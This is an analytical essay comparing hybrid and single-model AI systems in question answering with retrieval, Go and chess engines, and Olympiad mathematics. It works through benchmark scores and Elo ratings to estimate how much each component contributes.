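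Lewis and colleagues ran ablations on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The first version of RAG scored 44.0 per cent on the development questions. It scored 41.2 when they stopped training the neural retriever along with the language model, and 31.8 when they replaced the retriever with ordinary keyword search. Using a better search component therefore raised the score more than training the parts together did. On a fact-checking test, however, keyword search did slightly better than the neural retriever (75.1 against 74.5), perhaps because the claims contained many names.

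### Answering from memory

A language model can also answer from what it learned in training. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned Google's T5 models on questions without giving them any documents. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) added a retriever to a T5 model of the largest size. Atlas's encoder processes each of 20 passages separately, and its decoder draws on all of them as it writes the answer. This takes less computation than processing the passages as one long text, because the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

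The table gives the share of Natural Questions that each system answered with an exact match. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and RAG's parameter count covers only its language model.

| System | Year | Parameters | Retrieval | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2020 | 220 million | No | Full set | 25.9% |
| T5 | 2020 | 770 million | No | Full set | 28.5% |
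| T5 | 2020 | 3 billion | No | Full set | 30.4% |
| T5 | 2020 | 11 billion | No | Full set | 32.6% |
| T5 with extra practice on names and dates | 2020 | 11 billion | No | Full set | 34.8% |
| RAG | 2020 | 400 million | Yes | Full set | 44.5% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | No | 64, in the prompt | 39.6% |
| Atlas | 2022 | 11 billion | Yes | 64 | 42.4% |
| Atlas | 2022 | 11 billion | Yes | Full set | 60.4% |

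RAG scored about 10 points higher than a T5 model with more than 25 times as many parameters. Lewis and colleagues list slightly higher scores for the 11-billion-parameter models, 34.5 and 36.6, but RAG would still be well ahead. RAG is larger than its parameter count suggests, because it also needs the 2.1 billion words in its index.

Models that answered from memory improved slowly as they grew. Making T5 50 times larger added 6.7 points, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a memory-only model would need roughly 11 trillion parameters to match RAG. The same trend predicts 39.3 per cent for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM scored 39.6. That close match is partly luck, since PaLM was given only 64 examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 scored 29.9 with 175 billion parameters.

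Exact matching probably exaggerates the gap. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that it had rejected and found that only 62 per cent were definitely wrong. In other cases the model had phrased a right answer differently or given one of several right answers. After correcting for this and removing questions that couldn't be answered without more context, they estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8 per cent. They thought exact matching would wrongly reject fewer answers from retrieval systems, because those systems tend to copy the wording of the documents.

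### Did retrieval's lead last?

RAG scored 44.5 on this test in May 2020. No memory-only model that Izacard and colleagues listed in August 2022 had matched that score, so retrieval's lead lasted at least 27 months. The lead also seemed to grow, because the best retrieval score rose to 60.4 while the best memory-only score rose from 35.2, for a variant of T5, to 39.6.

The comparison behind this apparent rate effect is unfair to the memory-only models, because Atlas trained on the full set of examples and PaLM did not. When both had only 64 examples, Atlas led by 2.8 points with about a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters. Even then, Atlas adjusted its parameters using the examples. Better components also explain part of the growth, since researchers had worked on improving retrievers for two years.

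Training the parts together mattered more in Atlas than in RAG. Fine-tuned on 64 examples, Atlas scored 36.8 on Natural Questions when its retriever stayed fixed and 45.0 when the question encoder was trained too. Another group had attached Google Search to Gopher, an already trained model with 280 billion parameters. Given 15 examples, this system scored 38.4 by running Gopher 450 times per question. Atlas scored 38.7 with the same examples and a model 25 times smaller.

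Atlas also reports the four scores needed to test for an interaction. Izacard and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with and without retrieval. They fine-tuned it on five examples per subject, both as a separate model for each subject and as one model for all 57.

| | Separate models | One model for all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 36.1% | 43.5% |
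| With retrieval | 43.4% | 56.4% |

Retrieval and the broader training together added 5.6 points more than the sum of their separate gains (56.4 − 43.4 − 43.5 + 36.1). But the models sometimes favoured particular answer letters, which lowered the scores of the separately trained ones most. Correcting for this raises Atlas's scores from 43.4 to 47.9 and from 56.4 to 56.6, which would shrink the extra gain to 1.3 points if the memory-only scores stayed the same. A similar correction would probably change those too, so the true extra gain is uncertain.

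Retrieval still helped larger models. With the most training data, it added 13.9 points to a model with 770 million parameters, 9.5 to one with 3 billion and 11.8 to one with 11 billion. This roughly fits a level effect, in which retrieval raises scores by a similar amount at every model size.

But retrieval couldn't make up for every weakness of a smaller model. Chinchilla, a memory-only model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5 on MMLU with five examples per subject, while Atlas scored 47.9 even after the correction. Chinchilla's training used about 14 times as much computation. Many MMLU questions need calculation or an understanding of a subject, and a retrieved passage helps less with these than with a question about a date.

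### Agents that search repeatedly

RAG searches once, but some questions need a chain of searches in which each result determines the next query. OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of this ability, in April 2025. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes BrowseComp's questions as requiring several linked web searches, evidence from more than one document, and checking before the agent gives a short answer.

Such a test could show whether browsing and reasoning together add more than the sum of their separate gains. It would need four scores, for an ordinary model and a reasoning model, each with and without a browser. There is good reason to expect a large positive interaction. Suppose a question depends on three documents. An ordinary model that finds each one half the time will find all three for 12.5 per cent of questions. A reasoning model that finds each one 90 per cent of the time will find all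 three for 73 per cent. If neither can answer from memory, both score zero without a browser, and the interaction is about 60 points. Part of that would come from the choice of questions, because reasoning alone cannot raise the score on a test that neither model can pass from memory.

The four scores are also hard to obtain under comparable conditions. A company that trains a model to browse also changes its reasoning, so the versions with and without a browser differ in more than browser access. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026), a harder multilingual test that includes images, runs five recent models with three search arrangements. All three include search, so the two scores without a browser are missing. The design does help to separate a model's contribution from its search engine's, because in one arrangement each model uses its own company's search and in another they all use the same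 tools for up to 25 steps. The third arrangement is a team of agents with different roles, so its results would also reflect the harness.

BrowseComp-Plus gives researchers more control by pairing 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with relevant evidence, so one search will rarely find them all. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) uses the benchmark to study how retrieval affects an agent's answers, while *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) keeps the documents and search interface fixed and compares agents. Running every agent with every retriever would show how much the gains from each depend on the other. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, because one uses Qwen3-32B to mark the answers and the other uses GPT-4o.

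Comparisons over time are less reliable still, because the web changes. *UniACE* (2026) reports that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out some of the original questions because web pages were no longer accessible. An agent could therefore score lower in 2026 than in 2025 without having got any worse. Some new versions of the test are also much harder than plain text search. On the 300 questions of *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), which combine text with images, the best models in February 2026 succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, well below humans. Models have improved quickly since then, so that figure may be out of date.

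### Reading everything instead of searching

Newer language models can process tens of thousands of words or more at once. If all the relevant documents fit, the system can skip retrieval and give them to the model directly. This is the most direct way a single model could replace the retriever.

Giving a model the whole text can work well when the source is of limited size. *LongR* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning to find and use evidence inside a long text. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, the model had higher overall accuracy than both a system that retrieved passages once and an agent that searched repeatedly. The paper's explanation is that a retrieved passage can closely resemble the question but lack the surrounding text needed to make sense of it. An agent can search again, but it may never find the missing text if its queries are poor. The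 long-context model receives the whole text and needs no index.

*RAGSmith* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that long-context models can outperform retrieval when they read the full source, but that retrieval often gives similar answers after processing far less text. A system can come close to the quality of full reading by trying retrieval first and reading the whole source only when necessary. This is another hybrid, although its second component is just a different way of using the same model.

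Complicated retrieval has become less useful now that language models can read long texts. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared two elaborate multistage systems, ReadAgent and RAPTOR, with a simple method that retrieves passages and puts them back in their original order. The simple method matched or beat the other two on several tests when all three had the same limit on how much text the model could read. Much of the added complexity had apparently compensated for models that could read only a little text at a time.

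A question-answering system has to select what the model reads from a very large collection, because the model can't read all of it for every question. RAG's copy of Wikipedia held 2.1 billion words, so a model that could take in a million words at once would have to read it in 2,100 batches to answer a single question.

### Which parts survived

Language models came to do the work of most of Aristo's solvers. Clark and colleagues dropped the Markov logic networks and the solver that reasoned over tables, and by 2019 the remaining statistical and reasoning solvers added only a few points. Language models have since been trained to do part of the search planning as well. These skills stay useful from one year to the next, so a network can learn them once and apply them to new questions.

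Facts can change after a model is trained. In one of its wrong answers, T5 named James Brokenshire as the UK's secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The expected answer was his successor, Karen Bradley. A model that relies on memory needs more training to correct such an error, whereas a retrieval system needs only a newer document.

Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political posts whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018. They changed only RAG's Wikipedia index, without retraining. With the 2016 index, RAG correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2018 index it named 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less. The date of the index also matters on ordinary questions. Atlas's score on Natural Questions rose from 60.4 to 64.0 when Izacard and colleagues gave it a copy of Wikipedia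 from the same period as the questions.

A network is also unlikely to remember every obscure fact, such as which football club a player belonged to. Another set of questions, whose answers change over time, includes many about such facts. Atlas scored 57.7 per cent on this set with an index from the right year. T5, at the same size and with the same training questions, scored 12.1 per cent from memory, although the expected answers were from that same year.

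Retrieval has not replaced the model's memory either. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from its passages would have scored zero on those questions.

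## Go and chess programs that join search to neural networks

In question answering, language models replaced most older components. Neural networks now do much of the work in Go and chess programs too, but the strongest programs still search through possible moves while they play. Games allow unusually clean experiments, because researchers can switch off one component and have programs play each other hundreds of times.

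### The Elo scale

Elo ratings measure how strong players are relative to each other. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 64 per cent, a 200-point lead 76 per cent and a 400-point lead 91 per cent. Each extra 100 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' scores by about 1.8, whether they are beginners or champions. It is therefore reasonable to add up the points that different components contribute. However, ratings from different lists are not directly comparable, because only differences within a list are meaningful.

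### Monte Carlo tree search

A program that followed every possible line of play to the end would face more than 10^123 lines in chess and more than 10^359 in Go. It can stop each line early if it has some way to estimate who is winning, and it can skip most lines if it has some way to pick promising moves. Chess programmers wrote formulas that estimate who is winning. Nobody found a good formula for Go, and the strongest Go programs came to rely on Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps thousands of times:

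1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree. It prefers moves that have gone well and moves it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. Evaluation: it plays the game out from there with fast, partly random moves and notes who wins. Programmers call this a rollout.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every move on the path.

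The tree grows deepest along the moves that look best. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. By 2015 the best programs of this kind, Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs.

### How AlphaGo used its networks

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind added two neural networks to AlphaGo's tree search.

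The policy network estimates how likely an expert is to play each move. It learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and it predicted the expert's move 57.0 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. An early version memorised the results of whole games because successive positions in a game are so alike. The team retrained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

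In the selection step, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and u is a bonus:

u = c · P · √T / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited it, T is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant, which the team set to 5.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has P = 0.5, 79 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 10/80 = 0.31, for a total of 0.41. Move B has P = 0.1, 9 visits and an average of 0.05. Its bonus is 0.50, so its total is 0.55 and the search tries B next. If B's average stays the same, four more visits shrink its bonus enough for A to lead again.

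When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and mixes the results:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one rollout. The team set λ to 0.5, which gives v and z equal weight.

Components that played better alone did not always make AlphaGo better. The team used reinforcement learning to train a second policy network, which won more than 80 per cent of its games against the first. But the first worked better inside the search, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves. The team also tested a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69 per cent of games against the standard network without search but only 5 per cent with it, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

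### What each part was worth

The team rated AlphaGo with different combinations of its parts. Every version had 5 seconds per move on one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. In versions without the policy network, a simpler program based on small board patterns supplied the move probabilities.

| | Rollouts only | Value network only | Both |
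|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy network | 1,457 | 1,655 | 2,077 |
| With policy network | 2,416 | 2,177 | 2,890 |

The policy network playing alone, without any search, rated 1,517.

The table allows two calculations of interaction. Starting from search with rollouts, the policy network adds 959 points and the value network adds 620:

Interaction = 2,890 − 2,416 − 2,077 + 1,457 = −146

The two networks' contributions overlapped slightly, but together they still delivered 91 per cent of the sum of their separate gains. Starting instead from search with the value network, the question is how the policy network combines with rollouts:

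Interaction = 2,890 − 2,177 − 2,077 + 1,655 = +291

The policy network and the rollouts made each other more effective. One plausible reason is that a single rollout gives a very noisy estimate. When the policy network narrows the search to a few moves, each of those moves gets more rollouts and a more reliable average. Some versions played few games against each other, so the exact figures are uncertain.

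Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. The ratings do not support this, since the policy network alone was rated about 400 points below Crazy Stone's 1,929. One version did beat every rival using only the value network to evaluate positions, without rollouts, but it still used tree search.

The version with neither network, rated 1,457, was also weaker than Crazy Stone, partly because AlphaGo's rollouts contained less handcrafted knowledge of Go. Adding the two networks raised that version's rating by 1,433 points. The fairer comparison is with the best existing program, which AlphaGo led by 961 points.

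### Progress before and after AlphaGo

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free move given to the weaker player as a handicap. From 2009 to 2013, the Go program Zen gained close to one dan, or amateur rank, each year. Silver and colleagues equate one dan with roughly 230 Elo points, so AlphaGo's lead of 961 points equaled about four years of progress at the old rate.

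Faster hardware explains some of the jump. With one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo rated 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, though in a tournament with less time per move. Using one GPU put the method at a disadvantage, because it could not keep up with the search. Spreading the program over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs added only 250 points to the eight-GPU version's rating. Staffing also differed, with Brundage putting AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or university groups had built most earlier Go programs.

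However, other developers also made rapid gains by combining neural networks with search. Brundage writes that progress had slowed before 2015, and that Facebook's program darkfmcts3 then gained two or three dan within a few months. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. So the combination probably explains much of the improvement, and DeepMind's resources increased its effect.

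DeepMind's programs then improved much faster than Go programs had before:

| Program | Date | Specialised processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The names Fan and Lee refer to the champions those versions beat, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

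A gain of 2,041 points in two years is more than four times the old yearly rate. This is stronger evidence that combining techniques speeds up gains than anything in the Netflix or Watson cases, but it covers a short period and one well-funded team. The gain also came largely from replacing the hybrid's neural network with a better one, so it may instead reflect how fast neural networks were improving at the time. No independent program was strong enough to check the highest ratings.

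### What AlphaGo Zero removed, merged and kept

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues simplified AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They removed the human games, the handmade descriptions of the board and the rollouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

They kept the tree search and gave it a second job in training. The network starts with random settings and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network towards the search's choices. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better training examples. The quantity that training minimises is:

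(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network when its predicted result v differs from the actual winner z. The second penalises it when its move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small, which limits memorisation.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. These results seem to only partly support the bitter lesson, the idea that general methods beat human knowledge, because AlphaGo Master made most of the same gain while keeping human games and handmade features. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as Zero and was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The larger Zero added another 327, less than a quarter of the total gain, and longer training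 or a larger network could account for some of that.

The design of the network mattered more. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and attached each to the same search. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The merger saved computation, but the team thought it helped mainly by forcing one network to learn a representation of the board that served both purposes.

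Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, which was 2,130 points below the full program. In the original AlphaGo, the policy network alone rated 1,373 points below the full single-machine program. The two programs used different searches and hardware, but there is no sign that better networks were making search unnecessary.

By the same ratings, the single-machine AlphaGo of October 2015, at 2,890, stayed ahead of networks without search for at most two years. By the time AlphaGo Zero's network passed it, a hybrid that combined that network with search was rated more than 2,000 points above the network alone. The network had also learned from a search, so it was a single-method system only when it played.

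### A small, fast network for Stockfish

DeepMind soon extended the method to chess with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that AlphaZero's design came from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine. DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematical proof in AlphaProof.

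Stockfish uses alpha–beta search, which examines moves, the replies to them and further replies, skipping any branch that cannot change the decision. Suppose Stockfish has found a move that keeps the game level. If the first reply it checks to another move wins a piece, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. The search still covers a huge number of positions, so each evaluation must be fast. AlphaGo's policy network took about 3 milliseconds per position, which is far too slow for such a search.

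Stockfish's programmers found a suitable network in shogi, or Japanese chess. NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network", exploits the fact that one chess move changes very little on the board. Each input to the network stands for a piece on a particular square, and each has its own list of weights. The first layer simply adds up the lists for the inputs that are currently active:

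h = b + Σ wᵢ

Here b is a fixed starting list and wᵢ is the list for input i. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program does not need to calculate the sum again:

new h = old h − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

With 30 active inputs and 256 numbers in each list, starting from scratch would take 7,680 additions. The update takes 512 additions or subtractions, one-fifteenth as many. The later layers are small enough to calculate in full each time. As a result, NNUE runs well on ordinary CPUs.

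NNUE still slowed Stockfish down. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported more than 50 million positions per second with NNUE, about half the speed without it. Grace mentions a rule of thumb among chess programmers that doubling processor speed adds about 60 Elo points. If that still held for a much stronger engine, the network's more accurate evaluation of positions had to make up for a loss of about 60 points before it produced any gain.

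At first Stockfish used both NNUE and its handcrafted formula to evaluate positions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change, made the day Stockfish adopted NNUE, that restricted the network to positions where the two sides had fairly balanced material. The handcrafted formula was faster and good enough for the others. This version won 560 games, lost 400 and drew 2,208 against the version without the restriction. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the formula was no longer worth keeping by June 2023, and Stockfish 16 removed it. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network first shared evaluation with an older method and later replaced it, while the search remained.

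### Did NNUE speed up chess progress?

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests from August 2020. With one processing thread and 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, the new evaluation gained 93 points over 60,000 games. With eight threads and twice as much time, it gained 89 over 40,000 games. The old and new versions had the same time and number of threads, so these gains already reflect NNUE's slower speed.

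| Measure | Before NNUE | Around adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish team's tests | About 75 a year | 93 on one thread, 89 on eight | At least 35 from version 12 to 13 |
| CCRL rating list | 40 a year, 2006–2019 | 38 in 2020 | 27 in 2021, probably a part-year |

The first figure is an average over two years. The Stockfish team rated version 11, the last release before NNUE, 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. The CCRL figures, compiled in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, are for each year's best engine on a single processor, with 15 minutes for 40 moves.

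These figures fit a level effect, because NNUE brought more than a year's progress at once and the table shows no sign that later gains came faster. Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, from 2016, which the Stockfish team calculates as about 80 points a year. Spread over the same period, the jump from adopting NNUE accounts for about 18 of those 80 points.

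The CCRL list hardly shows a jump, which is odd for such a large change. Schröder (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, found that from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 the rating rose 43 points on CCRL, 95 on the CEGT list and 116 on the GRL list. He suspected that the gains differ because the lists use different programs to calculate ratings. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives a higher estimate of 130 points, which also includes other changes made between the two releases.

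A ceiling on ratings could hide a change in the rate of progress. If perfect play leads to a draw, even a much better engine cannot beat a nearly perfect one very often. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3,600, when Stockfish was around 3,400. Stockfish 12 has since reached 3,622 on the GRL list, so the estimate does not apply to every rating list. But draws did become more common with more computation, making up 45 per cent of games in the one-thread test of NNUE and 61 per cent in the eight-thread test. A constant gain of 40 points a year near the ceiling might therefore require more improvement than the same gain did in 2006.

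Each gain takes considerable work. For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, about 1.5 per cent. Weitzman's argument depends on a limit to how many combinations can be tested, and volunteers relax that limit by lending the project processor time. Stockfish also benefited from ideas and data from rival hybrids. The network in version 14, for example, learned partly from billions of positions supplied by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method.

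### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play chess without searching during play. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest.

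The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. It also rated 2299 in the team's own tournament, where Stockfish, the program it learned from, rated 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move.

Making the network larger helped less and less. Growing it from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling it again added 40. Even if every further doubling added 40 points, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that closing the gap may need a better design instead of a larger network.

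The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search:

| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network (from 1,992 to 2,470) and 440 to Leela's (from 2,418 to 2,858). The gain was 38 points smaller with the better network, a difference too small to distinguish from zero given the margins of error. This comparison is close to a direct test of Sutton's view against that of Zaharia and colleagues, because it puts a better model into an existing kind of hybrid. The hybrid kept almost all of its lead over the model alone, as we would expect if system design gives a lasting advantage. Sutton could reply that search is one of the two general methods he recommends.

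AlphaZero's lead has also lasted. Its method dates from 2017, yet in the 2024 tournament no network without search matched the rating it reached with 400 simulations. The Transformer came close on chess puzzles, solving 95.4 per cent against 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had found that a better way of encoding the training labels closed this gap. But AlphaZero was still 171 rating points stronger over whole games, where a player has to avoid mistakes for dozens of moves in a row.

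Better networks can recognise some features of a position that are hard to find by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. A search may find no progress for many moves without establishing that none is possible. The paper's network found the only move that drew and correctly evaluated the position as level.

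*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level with its policy network alone. The paper's own games are weak evidence for this, since BT4 played only five, winning all of them against a human rated a little above 2100. BT4 also learned through AlphaZero-style training, in which tree search chooses the moves that the network learns from. So much of the skill of the searchless players from both DeepMind and Leela comes from search during training.

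The leading engines still search during play. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) called Stockfish 17 the strongest chess engine and used it to label moves for its own searchless network. Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger in the Stockfish team's tests. Stockfish 17 had been in use since at least May 2025, so the gain was at most about 70 points a year, slightly below the rate before NNUE.

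## Mathematics: language models joined to formal provers and search

A chess program can learn from millions of its own games without a human judge because the rules determine who won. Proofs in ordinary prose have no such automatic check, and a language model can write a convincing one that is wrong. In 2024 Google DeepMind addressed this problem by joining language models to programs that derive or check every step. Its main test was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which pre-university students get six problems worth seven points each.

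### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, which appeared in January 2024, solves geometry problems with a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies a fixed set of geometric rules over and over until nothing new follows, and uses algebra to track angles, ratios and distances. It cannot add anything to the diagram, though, and many Olympiad proofs depend on a point that the problem never mentions. The language model supplies those points. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the loop:

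1. The engine deduces everything it can from the given facts.
2. If the conclusion is not among the results, the language model proposes a new point.
3. The engine adds the point to the diagram and deduces again.
4. The two repeat this until the engine reaches the conclusion.

In a very simple case, the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The model might propose adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal.

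Good proposals matter because the number of possible diagrams multiplies with each added point. If there are 100 sensible points to add at each step and the proof needs three of them, there are a million combinations to search. A model that always ranks the right point among its top ten cuts this to a thousand.

The engine also produced the language model's training data. DeepMind added random points to random diagrams, let the engine deduce what followed, and traced each result back to the fewest steps needed to prove it. This produced 100 million synthetic proofs without human examples. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from moves that its own search produced.

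### How a weak baseline inflated the gain

DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from Olympiads since 2000. It solved 25, against a reported 10 for Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. Wu's method gives every point coordinates and turns the diagram into polynomial equations. The statement that AB is perpendicular to CD, for example, becomes:

(x_B − x_A)(x_D − x_C) + (y_B − y_A)(y_D − y_C) = 0

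The method then checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the equations for the given facts.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method and solved 15 problems, even though their software could not express four of the 30. They then ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without the language model, and stopped when either program found a proof. The pair solved 21 problems on a laptop, with a five-minute limit per problem.

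| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as DeepMind reported it | 10 |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 15 |
| Symbolic engine alone | At most 15 |
| Symbolic engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine and Wu's method, side by side | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without its main pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method, side by side | 27 |

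The figure for the engine alone is an upper limit, because Sinha and colleagues report that their pair solved six more problems than any traditional method.

AlphaGeometry's lead over systems without a neural network therefore shrinks from 15 problems to 4 when it is compared with a stronger one. The average silver medallist would solve 22.9 of the 30 problems and the average gold medallist 25.9, so old techniques running on a laptop came close to the silver medallists' average.

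The language model still added at least 10 problems to the engine's score. It only proposes points in this loop and would prove nothing alone, so its own score is zero and the interaction is at least 25 − 15 − 0 + 0 = 10. Wu's method combines with the others much more weakly, because it runs side by side with them. Two programs run this way never solve a problem that both would miss alone, so their interaction on this measure cannot be positive.

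The specialised training also mattered. GPT-4, a far more general model, suggested points to the same engine and the pair solved only 15 problems.

Later work has made it less clear that the points have to come from a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, which chooses points by handwritten rules. If the engine fails, HAGeo reruns it with many different sets of extra points. If its performance matches the paper's title, a non-neural system caught up with AlphaGeometry in just under two years. By then, though, other hybrids had moved ahead. *GenesisGeo* (2025) reports that newer neuro-symbolic systems solved all 30 problems, and notes that purely symbolic search can become inefficient as extra points enlarge it.

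DeepMind's own hybrid also improved quickly. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the first version could solve only 54 per cent of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, partly because its geometric language was too narrow. The second version, ready by July 2024, six months after the first, solved 84 per cent. DeepMind had widened the language, made the engine about 100 times faster, replaced the language model and trained it on roughly ten times as much data. Because these changes were made together, the 30-point rise does not show whether the combination made each improvement more useful.

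### AlphaProof and the Lean checker

AlphaProof extends the approach beyond geometry. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and was published 16 months after AlphaProof's first Olympiad.

A Lean proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n might first rewrite the expression as n(n + 1), then treat even and odd n separately. Lean accepts each step only if its rules allow it, then lists what remains to be proved. The proof is complete when nothing remains.

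AlphaProof joins this checker to a pretrained language model and the AlphaZero learning method. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training:

1. A fine-tuned Gemini model translates about a million ordinary problems into Lean.
2. AlphaProof's language model proposes proof steps, and a tree search explores sequences of them.
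3. Lean checks each step, so the search keeps only valid ones.
4. Every complete proof becomes a training example, which makes the language model better at proposing steps for harder problems.

Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, so the translator presumably produced many versions of each problem. Some translations must have been wrong, but AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, and a valid disproof of a mistranslated problem is still useful for training.

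Language models had learned from vast amounts of ordinary mathematical writing but could not reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. Lean could, but people had written too few Lean proofs to train a model well. DeepMind combined the two by having the model generate proofs and Lean check them. The proofs that passed became training data, so DeepMind could use more computation to produce more data, as it had with self-play in Go.

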